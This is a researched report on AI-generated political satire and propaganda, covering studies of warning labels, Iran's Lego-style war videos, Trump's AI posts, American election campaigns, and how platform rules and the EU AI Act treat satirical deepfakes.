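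Another group in Orchinik and Rand's second experiment also learned which way the chatbot would argue, but this added no detectable protection. The general warning about motive seems to have been enough. It barely changed overall trust in generative AI, so it did not work by turning people against the technology.

The two experiments also used different material. One used a page of text on subjects few people had firm views about, and the other used a conversation that argued against the participant's opinion. Neither compared the two notices on the same material, so the difference in wording is the most likely explanation but not a proven one.

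Labels on images have had limited effects too. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, showed 1,018 people in the Netherlands false AI-generated images about climate change or immigration. Some images carried an AI label, some a fact-checker's label and some a community note, a correction that other users write beneath a post. Overall, the effects of the three did not differ significantly. Community notes worked best for immigration, especially among people with strong anti-migrant views, who may trust ordinary users more than institutions.

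These findings suggest that a "Made with AI" label does little to protect viewers from AI-generated satire. Viewers of a cartoonish roast already know that software made it, and the label gives them no reason to think better of the target. A notice about the motive behind a clip might do more, but on a campaign's own account, the candidate's name already makes the motive clear. Such a notice would probably help most with anonymous clips and meme pages, where viewers cannot see that a party or a foreign government is behind the joke.

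Warnings can also make people doubt real recordings. In the second experiment by Clark and Lewandowsky, the general reminder did not make people more likely to think that the deepfake was fake, but it lowered belief in both the confession and a real recording. Telling people that a real video was fake convinced many of them. A politician caught saying something damaging could exploit that doubt by calling the recording an AI parody.

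### When the joke passes for news

Satire can also mislead people who do not realise that it is a joke. In *Too many people think satirical news is real* (2019), the communication researchers R. Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Shannon Poulsen reported on surveys that repeatedly asked Americans about widely circulating false political claims, some of which had begun as jokes. For eight of the 23 claims from the *Babylon Bee*, a conservative satire site, at least 15 per cent of Republicans were confident that the claim was true. Democrats were fooled more often by *The Onion*, and nearly one in eight was certain that Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to Donald Trump, had questioned the value of the rule of law.

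Those jokes were plain text, with no cloned voice. They worked as false news because they matched what readers already thought of the other side, which is what good satirists aim for.

Garrett and Poulsen then tested remedies in *Flagging Facebook Falsehoods*, also from 2019. They compared flags from fact-checkers, flags from other users and flags stating that the publisher describes itself as a humour site. The humour flag worked best, reducing belief and willingness to share, particularly among people inclined to believe the post. They found no evidence that the other two flags helped, although with 218 participants they could have missed a modest benefit.

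The humour flag may have succeeded because it fills a hole in the story. When a fact-checker flags a claim as false, readers are left wondering why anybody would publish it. A humour flag explains why, without accusing the publisher of lying. A "Made with AI" label neither marks the claim as false nor explains why someone published it.

Correcting the belief may not undo the harm to the target, however, because the reader would still have seen the person ridiculed, and ridicule caused the extra damage in Jazaieri and Rucker's experiments. Garrett and Poulsen measured belief and sharing, which are the right outcomes for misinformation but only part of what a campaign wants from a roast.

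A clip can also lose the part that shows it is a joke. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Chadwick describes an experiment he ran with Cristian Vaccari on 2,005 British adults. It used a 2018 BuzzFeed video in which Barack Obama appears to talk crudely until the video reveals that the actor Jordan Peele is speaking. Vaccari and Chadwick made three cuts of the video, and the deceptive ones left out this explanation. Those cuts did not convince people that Obama had said the words, but they left many unsure, and that uncertainty lowered trust in news on social media. Anyone who trims and reposts a campaign's parody could have the same effect, whatever the campaign intended.

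Labelling some jokes could make viewers more likely to believe the unlabelled ones. Spearing and colleagues cite research in which warnings on some false stories led people to assume that unmarked stories were accurate. If a platform flagged *The Onion* but missed a new AI parody account, users might reasonably take that account's clips for news.

### From realistic fakes to obvious jokes

Researchers have concentrated on fakes that try to deceive, which may be the less common kind. According to Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the many faces of political deepfakes*, most of the deepfakes in a database of political examples were not meant to mislead, and some were absurd jokes about politicians. How far the research on deceptive fakes applies to synthetic satire depends on what the viewer retains from a particular clip.

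They apply most directly to clips that put invented words into a realistic voice. The cartoon town hall makes a claim about what Mamdani thinks, just as the bar video makes a claim about what Carter did. A viewer who has been warned about the clips could still believe either claim.

A roast that makes no factual claim, such as the "delusion pills" advert, leaves no false belief for a correction to remove, but a feeling about the target could remain. Hameleers and colleagues found that ratings of Pelosi fell while opinions about the riot did not change, which gives some reason to expect this.

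But the harm to Pelosi and Buma was greatest among their own supporters, because the leader seemed to betray what they believed in. A roast is unlikely to reproduce that. A video of Hochul handing out pills doesn't show her betraying her supporters' beliefs, and a Democrat who dislikes it can blame Blakeman. Republicans who enjoy it mostly have a low opinion of Hochul already, so they have little room to think worse of her. On this reasoning, an obvious roast would most affect people with weak views of the target, the group for which the Pelosi experiment provides the least evidence.

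A fair test would present the same invented quotation as a realistic video to one group, a cartoon with a cloned voice to another and a written joke to a third, while a comparison group saw none of them. The researchers would need to ask separately whether participants believe the event happened, whether they believe the politician holds that view and how warmly they feel towards the politician. Asking again a week later would show whether any change in feeling fades, as it did for Pelosi and Buma. A separate group should see the material repeatedly, because a second viewing deepened the harm to Pelosi without increasing belief in the video, and a campaign that posts daily reaches its audience far more than twice.

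## What happened when AI satire was used in campaigns and war?

In 2025 and 2026, AI satire reached very large audiences during a war and several American election campaigns, but no known study measured whether it changed viewers' minds. The available data are view counts, spending totals, opinion polls and election results. Using any of these to show persuasion would require knowing what people would have thought or done without the videos.

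### Lego-style videos in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On 7 March a small Tehran outlet called Explosive Media began posting AI animations in English showing the war's leaders as Lego-style figures. Its earlier videos, one-minute clips in Farsi with human presenters, drew little attention, according to *Explosive Media* (2026) by Rapid Response Mechanism Canada (RRM Canada). RRM Canada is a unit of the Canadian foreign ministry that tracks foreign information operations.

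Many of the videos are rap songs that taunt Donald Trump. *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos* (McNeil, 2026) describes one in which an Iranian commander raps while Trump falls into a bullseye made of "Epstein files", the government's records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In another, which lasts two minutes and 40 seconds, a Lego Trump plays dice in a casino, drifts above a graveyard of sunken American ships and ends up under a gravestone dated 1946–2026, according to *Slopaganda Comes of Age* (Al Yafai and El-Kholy, 2026).

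The writers know American politics well. McNeil lists jokes about the bruising on Trump's hand, quarrels within his movement and the confirmation hearing of Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. The BBC describes a video in which George Floyd lies under a policeman's boot while the lyrics declare that Iran stands up for everyone the American system has wronged. The clips also share a cast and follow the war as a running plot, so they are more like a serial than Blakeman's drug advert is.

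Some of the Lego videos also make factual claims. One shows Iranian forces capturing an American pilot they had shot down, although American officials say that special forces rescued him on 4 April. The outlet's spokesman told the BBC that the rescue might have been a cover for stealing uranium. A TikTok influencer in the United States then told viewers that the Lego videos were the first to reveal the true story of the mission. That is only one person, but it is the clearest sign of persuasion in this case, even though the video was plainly a cartoon.

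### Who was behind the videos

RRM Canada's evidence for a link to the Iranian state centres on one man, who presents more than twenty of Explosive Media's Farsi videos. A man who strongly resembles him appears as a collaborator on one of its Lego-style videos, and in 2024 worked on the social media team of Saeed Jalili, who was then running for president and who represents the Supreme Leader on Iran's national security council. Jalili later directed his Telegram subscribers to Explosive Media.

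RRM Canada dates that post to June 2025, but its endnote cites one from January 2025, five months before the launch date it gives for the outlet. The BBC says the outlet's videos first appeared in early 2025, which would fit the endnote. This error doesn't invalidate the connection. RRM Canada says in its summary that it "directly linked" the operation to the state, but in its detailed assessment it says the outlet is "likely linked" to Jalili. "Likely linked" fits the evidence better, because a shared staff member does not show that an official ordered the videos.

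The outlet has given differing accounts of its ties to the Iranian state. It has denied any link and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. In Al Jazeera's *Vengeance For All*, a spokesman acknowledged that state media buy some of its finished videos, but argued that selling finished work left the group independent. The man the BBC calls Mr Explosive at first denied working for the government, then admitted that the regime was a "customer". In earlier messages to the BBC, he had said that Iranian officials directly commissioned several projects.

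A client who commissions a video can choose its message, unlike one who buys a finished video. Explosive Media also worked online while the government kept most Iranians off the internet, and Mr Explosive said he was using "journalist internet" that the government had granted. Together, this evidence supports the view that the state tolerated the outlet and paid for some of its work. How far officials shaped the Lego videos is still unknown.

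### Eighty-three million of what?

Reports of the videos' success mix several numbers that count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 83 million | Views of Explosive Media's Lego-style videos, or viewers, depending on the sentence | March 2026 |
| 200 million | RRM Canada's estimate of people who saw at least one AI Lego-style video | March 2026 |
| More than 1 billion | Views of all posts by two pro-Iran networks on X | First month of the war |
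| About 900 million | Views of all posts by Iranian embassies and officials | First 50 days of the war |

RRM Canada writes that at least 83 million "users" watched, but elsewhere it calls the same figure "total views". It is probably a count of views, because RRM Canada's graph adds up views on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. If viewers watched four clips each on average, the audience would be about 21 million people.

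The figure could also be too low, since YouTube and other platforms removed some of the videos and the graph leaves out X. RRM Canada cites the removals as a reason to think the true number is higher, but doesn't explain how it arrived at 200 million. The 83 million figure is more reliable, as long as it is read as a count of views. Accounts located in Russia and Iran supplied only about 4 per cent of those views. The graph groups all other countries together, so it doesn't show how many of the viewers were American.

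The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, examined two networks of roughly 20 accounts each in *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026). The networks collected about 772 million and 370 million views, but those totals include ordinary text and false news as well as Lego clips. The larger network's most popular post was a list of the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz. ISD found no firm evidence that a state ran either network.

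Even so, RRM Canada cites the billion figure as an estimate for Iran's "broader AI-driven operations", and Small Wars Journal (2026) opens its discussion of the impact of Iran's information operations with it. The figure covers everything two networks posted on one platform, but it is now used to measure what AI propaganda achieved.

The total for embassies and officials in ISD's *Iran's diplomats launch a meme war* has a similar problem, because it combines AI videos, such as one of Jesus slapping Trump, with jokes that needed no AI. Middle East Institute, NUS's *Iran's Plastic Propaganda Coup* describes one such joke, a post of a blank-faced dog captioned as someone who had waited all night for Iranian civilisation to be destroyed, after Trump threatened to destroy it. Likes on the official accounts rose about thirtyfold compared with the 50 days before the war. The war itself must account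 for much of that increase, and nobody has separated its effect from that of the change in style or the use of AI.

### American opinion before and after the first video

Several outlets declared Iran the winner early. 404 Media titled a 2026 article *Iran is winning the AI slop propaganda war*, and Al Jazeera credited the Lego videos with winning the narrative war against Trump. McNeil, more carefully, wrote that it wasn't clear how much influence the memes had had.

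Most Americans already opposed the war before the first Lego video appeared. PBS News' *Majority of Americans oppose military action in Iran, new poll finds* (2026) reports a poll from the war's first week in which 56 per cent opposed the military action and support had barely changed since January. ABC News (2026) compares two Ipsos polls, one from the first two days of the war and one from 6–9 March. Approval of the strikes was 27 per cent in the first and 29 per cent in the second, and disapproval was 43 per cent in both.

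*War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) reviewed the high-quality polls from the war's first two months. Support for the war never rose the way it often does when a country goes to war. Ipsos found 38 per cent support in mid-March and 35 per cent at the end of the month. YouGov's figure fell from 35 per cent on 17 March to 31 per cent on 20 April, but its wording had changed from "attacks on Iran" to "the war with Iran", and "war" was the term that drew the least support.

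So the videos could account for a drift of at most three or four points. In the same weeks, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, petrol prices rose, and more people came to expect a long war. Any of these could explain a drift that small.

The polls don't show that the videos failed, either. If 15 per cent of American adults had seen a clip, and it had moved each of them as much as the average 2016 campaign advert moved opinions of its target (about 1.2 points out of 100), the national average would have shifted by 0.18 points, far less than the margin of error of about 3 points in an ordinary poll of 1,000 people. Approval of the war has many other causes, so pollsters would have had a better chance of finding an effect by asking about a belief that few other sources were spreading, such as the story that the pilot's rescue was a raid for uranium.

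RRM Canada cites the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which attributes the videos' success to humour and to their reach among "politically uninvested people". If that is right, it matters because people with weak opinions are easier to persuade and usually avoid war news. But somebody who doesn't follow politics would miss a joke about Hegseth's confirmation hearing, though they could still enjoy the Lego figures and the music. Testing the claim would require data on who watched the videos, which view counts don't provide.

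### Trump's AI posts

No one has measured how Trump's posts affect opinion either, but pollsters have asked Americans what they think of the posts.

Trump's Truth Social account published 36 AI-made posts between his inauguration and October 2025, according to Tuquero (2025) in *The AI president*. Of these, 21 glorified Trump or the administration, 12 degraded opponents and three promoted a policy. Most were therefore closer to soft fakes than to satire. They included depictions of Trump as the pope, Superman and an orchestra conductor. The most widely shared post, with 19,400 reshares, was a roast video that put a sombrero and moustache on Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, while a fake Chuck Schumer announced that nobody likes Democrats.

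The pace has since increased. The Financial Times counted at least 75 AI-made posts by Trump between January and late May 2026, and Mediaite's *Trump Has Averaged a Whopping 19 Truth Social Posts a Day* (2026) reports that 57 of them came in the first three weeks of May. April had eight, leaving about ten for January to March. The Irish Times' *Inside Donald Trump's AI slopaganda machine* (2026) puts his total posts in that time at more than 2,700, so AI posts were still under 3 per cent.

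Officials defend the posts as humour. Trump answered complaints about the pope image by asking, "They can't take a joke?" After Trump posted a video of himself flying a jet and dumping sewage on protesters, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called it satire and said Trump was arguably the most effective person at using social media to make a point. Alex Mahadevan, who directs a media literacy programme, told DW that the White House wants engagement and that the images are very good at getting it. PBS News' *Trump's team keeps posting AI portraits of him and we keep clicking* cites a White House official as saying that the administration's accounts have gained more than 16 million followers. Some of those followers may be journalists or opponents, so the figure is weak evidence of support.

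*Most Americans react negatively when shown three AI-generated videos* (2025) reports a YouGov survey of 1,091 adults that began two days after the jet video appeared. YouGov asked whether they had already seen that video and two others, then showed them all three.

| Video | Democrats who had seen it | Republicans who had seen it | All adults who disapproved of the post | Republicans who approved | Republicans who disapproved |
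|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump drops sewage on protesters | 50% | 30% | 70% | 42% | 43% |
| Agents arrest Barack Obama | 21% | 14% | 69% | 48% | 38% |
| Gaza as a Trump resort | 26% | 13% | 66% | 45% | 35% |

Only 21 per cent of adults called the jet video funny, and 60 per cent called it unpresidential. "Funny" was the most popular description among Republicans, but only 43 per cent of them chose it. Democrats were the most likely to have seen the videos, although they were the least likely to enjoy them. Critics and news programmes probably spread the videos, but Democrats may also remember such a video better because it angered them.

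These answers measure approval of a post, not a change in how people see Trump, Obama or the protesters. The two can differ widely, as they did with an AI image Trump posted in April 2026. It showed him in white and red robes, in the manner of Jesus, with one hand on a sick man's forehead and light shining from the other. Trump deleted it the next morning and said he had taken it for a picture of a doctor. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that 87 per cent of adults and 79 per cent of Republicans reacted negatively. About nine in ten white evangelical Protestants disliked the image, yet roughly seven in ten still approved of the job Trump was doing.

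Al Yafai and El-Kholy see the backlash as a sign that Trump's supporters have begun to take the AI posts both seriously and literally. They may be right, but the backlash had little visible effect on his approval. In the polling average that Ramsay and Gallagher cite, his approval stood at 39 per cent on 7 April, six days before the image appeared, and stayed flat for several months. If the most disliked AI post of his presidency didn't visibly change his average rating, the effect of a successful one would probably be just as hard to detect. The average could still hide a small loss, or losses in one group offset by gains in another.

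### Spencer Pratt in Los Angeles

Because an election is a harder measure than a poll, commentators were quick to judge AI satire by the Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2026. Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star and registered Republican, ran against the mayor, Karen Bass, and a city councillor, Nithya Raman. According to the Washington Examiner's *Los Angeles mayoral primary results*, AI videos that showed Pratt as Batman swooping over a burning city and fighting Bass with lightsabers drew millions of views. The videos combined a soft fake of the candidate with a deep roast of his opponent, and were made by supporters, according to 2 News' *Election 2026 Los Angeles Mayor* (2026).

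With 99 per cent of ballots counted, Pratt was third with just over a quarter of the vote, 3.5 percentage points behind Raman and nearly 9 behind Bass, according to *Spencer Pratt concedes LA mayoral race with combative message* (2026). ABC7 News' *Spencer Pratt responds to L.A. mayoral race loss in new video* gives late totals of 246,333 votes for Raman and 216,783 for Pratt. The two reports agree, since a 29,550-vote gap equal to 3.5 points implies about 844,000 votes in all and a 25.7 per cent share for Pratt. These counts are near-final, not certified.

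Scher (2026), in *The Defeat of Spencer Pratt Is a Defeat of AI Slop*, concludes that viral AI content may win views but not votes, and that it reduced Pratt's chances. His defeat is not enough evidence for that conclusion. Pratt needed another 3.5 points of the vote to reach the run-off, assuming Raman's share stayed the same. The average presidential advert that Coppock and colleagues tested moved voting intentions by an estimated 0.7 points. If the videos had worked as well as that on every voter in the city, they would have closed about a fifth of the gap, and Pratt would still have lost.

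His quarter of the vote isn't good evidence that the videos worked either. Pratt was already famous. He had lost his home in the Palisades fire, and he campaigned on anger about the recovery, crime and homelessness. The Washington Examiner also credits a strong performance in the first televised debate, and notes that doubts about his readiness for office followed him throughout. Without the videos he might have won 22 per cent or 28 per cent, and there is no way to tell which from the vote count.

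The fan videos may also have been a sign of support that had built up for other reasons, since people who make Batman videos for a candidate are already enthusiastic about him. Most of the millions of views may have come from outside Los Angeles, because the campaign had become a national story.

A campaign could learn more by paying to show such a video in randomly chosen neighbourhoods and comparing the results by precinct. This wouldn't work for fan videos that spread on their own, because nobody decides who sees them.

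### The 2026 midterms

The congressional elections of November 2026 brought AI video into ordinary campaign advertising. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, November 2026) cites a count by Poynter, a journalism institute, that puts the spending at over 3,000 times the 2024 level. The multiple is so large partly because the 2024 level was low, at an implied figure of only about $62,000. About 90 per cent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party.

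The $187 million paid for showing adverts to people. This spending shows that campaigns expected AI adverts to be worth running, or at least cheap enough to make that they could spend the savings on airtime, but not that the adverts worked better than others. Comparing candidates who used them with candidates who did not would mostly mean comparing Republicans with Democrats, in a year when a Republican president was unpopular.

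By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. Fortune (October 2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that more than 70 per cent of them did not disclose the use of AI. That is at least 155 videos. The percentage does not distinguish cartoons that viewers recognise at once from realistic doubles of candidates.

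Nobody appears to have counted how many of the midterm adverts were jokes. Their uses of AI ranged from replacing stock footage to making deepfakes, so a large part of the $187 million probably had nothing to do with humour. The Star's *Fervent and fake* (2026) describes AI avatars of glamorous blonde women, in swimsuits or military fatigues, who praised Trump and attacked his rivals. These weren't comic either. Trump's own feed was more playful. AFP's *Strategic distraction?* (2026) mentions posts showing handcuffed extraterrestrials and an orbital missile command centre, which analysts saw as an attempt to dominate attention before the vote. Those posts needed no advertising budget, so a total for promoted adverts may miss much of the satire.

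### Jokes for people who already agree

Much AI humour circulates among people who share its politics. In *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces*, Gaba and De Cristofaro (2025) studied images from the anonymous message board 4chan, particularly its far-right politics section. Users there trade tips on making AI images under the heading "memetic warfare". The researchers gathered 900 images from April to July 2024 and, after running them through a detector, had 66 distinct AI-made images. About 70 per cent of these expressed strong far-right views, often by parodying public figures or progressive causes. Nineteen contained racist elements, and nineteen contained antisemitic ones.

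Some of the jokes would mean nothing to an outsider. One shows a frightened sheriff beside a character from the video game *Minecraft*. It refers to a man who had threatened the sheriff with violence and added "in Minecraft", as if that made the threat harmless. People who know this convention will get the joke, which makes light of the threat. Other jokes use a friendly style, as Explosive Media does with Lego. One antisemitic image is styled as a poster for a Pixar film.

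The sample is small and probably skewed. More than 800 of the 900 images came from a single X account that collects 4chan material, and whoever ran it may have preferred the most shocking pictures. Gaba and De Cristofaro also looked only at the images, so they can't say how the images affected viewers. If Ford and Ferguson are right that disparaging jokes loosen the restraint of people who are already prejudiced, the effect should be strongest on a board like this, and it wouldn't require changing anyone's views.

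On TikTok the material is often gentler. *Postdigital Propaganda*, a 2026 dissertation, looks at soldiers performing skits to Minions music, fans' edits of old footage of politicians, and AI pictures of babies flying on eagles. None of these posts makes a claim that could be false. The dissertation argues that they spread because of the feelings they arouse, and that they bind people to a political side without arguing for anything. It studies how platforms organise attention rather than how single messages persuade, so it supports claims about how such posts spread but doesn't show whether they affect votes.

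A campaign might reasonably settle for pleasing its own supporters. Getting one more supporter to vote adds one vote to the margin, while getting an opposing voter to switch adds two, but supporters are much easier to reach and amuse. The petition experiments support this approach, since AI conversations raised signing mostly among people who already backed the cause. However, the Instagram and TikTok creators that Chmel and colleagues studied changed opinions without any detectable effect on voting.

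Satire that pleases a campaign's supporters can also motivate its opponents. YouGov's sample was about 31 per cent Democratic and 32 per cent Republican, and among 1,000 adults, about 155 Democrats and 96 Republicans had seen the video of Trump dropping sewage on protesters. If it had made 1 per cent of each group more likely to vote, it would have helped Democrats more than Republicans. To help Republicans, it would have had to motivate them at least 1.6 times as strongly as it motivated Democrats, and only 42 per cent of Republicans approved of it. A clip seen mainly by supporters would do better by this calculation, and the sewage video may be unusual because it became national news. But a campaign that wants millions of views can't easily keep its opponents from watching.

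## Do platforms and election laws let satire through?

Platforms and election laws allow obvious AI satire almost everywhere. As of late 2026, the big platforms and most American state laws target realistic fakes that could deceive people, while the European Union asks for a discreet label on realistic satire and generally ignores cartoons. The difficult cases are clips that combine a joke with a factual claim, such as a cartoon in which a politician's cloned voice says things the politician never said. Satirists can also lose their accounts for reasons unrelated to whether anyone believed the satire.

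### What the platforms allow

Meta's *Misinformation* policy classes humour and satire as harmless uses of untrue statements, like everyday exaggeration. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes falsehoods only when they are likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with voting or a census. Its voting rules ban false polling dates and false claims about whether a candidate is running, with no exception for comedy. Meta could therefore remove a campaign post that jokingly told opponents to vote a day late.

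X's *Authenticity* (2025) policy bans sharing manipulated media as authentic when it could cause widespread confusion or serious harm, but lets people share the same media in "non-deceptive ways". X's *Violent Content* rules also allow humour and satire, including memes. But parody accounts must carry a label, use a different profile picture from the person they imitate, and include a word such as "parody" or "fake" in both the account name and the description. These requirements don't apply to Blakeman when he mocks Hochul from an account in his own name.

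Under its public interest exceptions, TikTok may leave up satire that would otherwise break its rules. It can still attach a warning or keep the video out of the For You feed, which recommends clips to people who don't follow the account. An unknown satirist could lose most of their audience without the feed. The exception matters because TikTok bans AI content that misleads people about matters of public importance, according to an archive of its rules kept by ConductAtlas (2026). TikTok updated its guidelines in September 2026, but the changes described in ConductAtlas' *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Influence Operations Prohibition* concern regulated goods.

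YouTube's exception is narrower. Under its *Misinformation policies*, the company may allow a video whose purpose is to condemn, dispute or satirise misinformation. That covers a sketch making fun of a false rumour, but it's less clear that it covers one that spreads a false rumour for laughs. Most political satire on YouTube doesn't need an exception, because the company bans doctored videos only when they mislead users and may pose a serious risk of "egregious harm". TikTok's *Misinformation* rules for advertisers have an exception similar to YouTube's, and also permit animation that viewers can clearly recognise as fiction.

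Rules on AI labels also depend on realism. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to disclose realistic AI content, such as a scene in which a public figure appears to confess to a theft. They don't have to disclose a video of someone riding a unicorn, or an AI-made missile in a fully animated video. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) says that since May 2026 the label on a photorealistic video has appeared directly below the player, or on the picture for a short clip. Any label on an animated video is in the expanded description, which viewers have to open. Neither kind of label affects how YouTube recommends the video or whether it earns money.

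Meta's labeling requirement exempts cartoon-style video and all still images. A Facebook user could post a picture of Trump healing the sick without labeling it, although Meta can add a label itself if an image is photorealistic and creates a particularly high risk of deceiving the public about an important matter.

Meta requires a label on songs with AI-generated vocals, and YouTube requires disclosure when AI-made music is the main focus of a video. A Lego-style rap video could therefore need a label for its soundtrack but not for its pictures.

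The rules are even harder to apply to copied voices. Meta's rule covers realistic-sounding audio, so the town-hall cartoon from Blakeman's campaign would need a label on Facebook. YouTube's rule is less clear. The company asks creators to disclose when a real person appears to say something they never said, but it exempts unrealistic content, and the cartoon fits both descriptions.

### Fact-checkers and Community Notes

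Outside the United States, Meta relies on independent fact-checkers, who can rate a post "Satire" as well as "False", "Altered" or "True", according to Meta's *How fact-checking works*. Before they review a post, Meta may temporarily show it lower in people's feeds if software predicts that it is misinformation. One signal is comments expressing disbelief, which an absurd joke can also attract. A satirical post could therefore lose part of its audience before a fact-checker clears it, and a topical joke may be out of date by then.

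In the United States, Meta instead uses Community Notes, in which ordinary users write the corrections. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, every note must link to a supporting source and appears only once enough other contributors rate it helpful. A source can show that Mamdani never spoke the line in the town-hall cartoon. It is easy to find a source proving that a clip was a joke if the clip came from a self-described satire site, but much harder if an anonymous account cropped and reposted it.

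X's note-writing form has options for both jokes that need a note and jokes that don't. In Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023), a contributor defends a note on a satirical post because the form has an option for jokes that people might mistake for fact. In Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2025), another contributor objects to a note on a joke because "clearly satirical/joking" is a listed reason not to add one. The options are consistent, but contributors have to guess whether other users will take a joke as fact. People who volunteer to check facts probably recognise more satire than the average user, so they may see no need for a note that others would find useful.

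When contributors do add a note identifying a post as a joke, the evidence supports this. Such a note resembles the humour flag, which worked best of the flags that Garrett and Poulsen tested.

### Telling a joke from a lie

Surveys by Garrett, Bond and Poulsen showed that people mistake satire for fact often enough to worry about. The surveys did not show people the original articles, where they might have recognised the joke, so the figures don't quite measure how often people fail to spot satire. They may better reflect what happens online, where claims often circulate without their source.

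Software can also flag jokes as lies. Even an accurate system would do so often, because most AI political clips are not meant to deceive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users post 100,000 such clips in a day, of which 5,000 are deceptive and the rest are jokes or harmless. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of the deceptive clips and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others would flag 4,500 deceptive clips and 9,500 that are jokes or harmless.

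- Deceptive clips flagged: 5,000 × 0.90 = 4,500
- Harmless clips flagged: 95,000 × 0.10 = 9,500
- Share of flags that are wrong: 9,500 ÷ 14,000 = 68 per cent

Even if the classifier wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of harmless clips, that would be 950 clips, about 17 per cent of all the clips it flagged. In either case, a platform that removed everything its software flagged would delete a lot of comedy.

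TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) describes a more cautious system. Its software automatically removes only videos it identifies as violations with high confidence, mostly clear-cut cases such as nudity, and sends doubtful cases to human moderators. It may also send them videos with very high view counts, so popular satire is more likely than obscure satire to get human review.

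TikTok also uses AI to extract factual claims from videos so that moderators can check them. This would help with the town-hall cartoon, which contains a verifiable quotation, but not with Blakeman's drug advert. The advert's literal claim that Hochul supplies "delusion pills" is false, but nobody believes it. Its implied claim that she is out of touch about the cost of living is an opinion, and TikTok allows critical commentary on politicians.

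### Why YouTube removed Explosive Media

The best-known removal of AI satire is YouTube's removal of Explosive Media, the Tehran outlet behind the Lego-style videos, and officially it did not depend on any of these judgements. YouTube first suspended the outlet on 27 March 2026, a spokesperson told AFP, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). By 10 April the channel was down. Combs reports in *Iran-linked AI Lego video account removed by YouTube* that the group wrote on X that YouTube had removed it "again" for "violent content". The group asked whether Lego-style animations were "actually violent".

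The following week, YouTube gave a different reason, saying it had terminated the channel for breaking its policies on spam, deceptive practices and scams. Those policies cover misleading thumbnails, comment spam, financial scams and unauthorised use of other people's material, among other things. The National could not find out which part the channel had broken.

Both explanations could be true, since YouTube might have penalised one video for violence and later closed the channel for something else. Only the notice YouTube sent to the group would settle this. The group's appeal for cryptocurrency donations is an unlikely cause, because it came on 15 April, when the channel had already been down for days. YouTube may have closed the channel for copying Lego's style, though Lego had not responded to questions about the videos. YouTube may also have objected to the group's claims of independence,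 but the company did not say so.

The group lost YouTube but kept its accounts on X, TikTok and Telegram. Instagram blocked it for several hours on 9 April. The Jerusalem Post relays mid-April reports that Instagram had removed the group, but The National listed its Instagram account as active at about the same time.

Platforms can moderate content, by judging what a video shows or claims, or conduct, by judging how someone runs an account. YouTube cited conduct when it closed the channel. Its content rules would have been awkward to apply because, even when a Lego video made a false claim, a cartoon was a poor match for a rule against doctored footage that misleads users.

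A company that judges conduct rather than content doesn't have to decide whether a joke is funny, fair or partly true. Rules about conduct apply equally to every political side if the company enforces them equally, and software can do much of the enforcement. TikTok reports that its automation stopped more than two billion spam accounts from being created in 2024.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can't easily check the decision. YouTube is an American company, and the channel mocked an American president during a war, so some viewers will assume that "spam" was a pretext. Nothing YouTube published proves them wrong. If YouTube had briefly explained what the channel did, such as running duplicate accounts or hiding who controlled it, people could judge whether a prolific comedian might lose a channel the same way.

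### The European Union's light label

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required people who use AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. If the deepfake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work", they must still disclose the use of AI, but in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work" (quoted in Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*).

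The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed several deadlines, but not this one, as the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The delay on labelling concerns a separate duty, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. It gives companies whose AI systems were on the market before 2 August longer to build machine-readable marks into their output.

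Much AI satire falls outside Article 50(4) because it doesn't meet the law's definition of a deepfake. In guidelines issued on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) explains that a deepfake must closely resemble something that exists or plausibly could, and must be capable of passing for authentic or truthful. A depiction of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower or of mice arguing about cheese does not qualify, and presumably neither does one of a Lego Trump falling into a bullseye.

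The test does not depend on an average viewer, so a clip may meet it if it would fool children, elderly people or others who are easily misled, and the maker could foresee that they would see it. The maker's intentions don't matter. Makers don't have to anticipate every repost beyond the audience they could reasonably expect, so the rule only partly deals with jokes that lose their context as they spread.

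Cartoons with copied voices are again hard to classify. The Commission counts the cloned voices of real podcast presenters discussing the news as a deepfake, but it excludes copied voices for fictional characters as long as nobody is deceived about who is speaking. A cartoon Mamdani talking in the real Mamdani's voice is somewhere in between, and the invented quotation makes it more likely to mislead.

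The Commission reads "evidently" strictly, so a realistic clip whose satirical nature is unclear to its audience needs the ordinary, prominent label. Whether the satire is evident depends on factors such as irony or exaggeration in the style, where the clip appears, and what its audience expects. A deepfake that both informs and entertains also needs the ordinary label.

The Commission's example of satire is an AI-altered image that puts a politician in a scene clearly meant to criticise their decisions humorously. Blakeman's drug advert would probably qualify if he were campaigning in Europe. If the video itself had listed the rate rises he put in the accompanying text, it would be partly informative and might need the full label. The realistic double of James Talarico in Ken Paxton's advert makes no obvious joke, so it would probably not qualify for the lighter rule.

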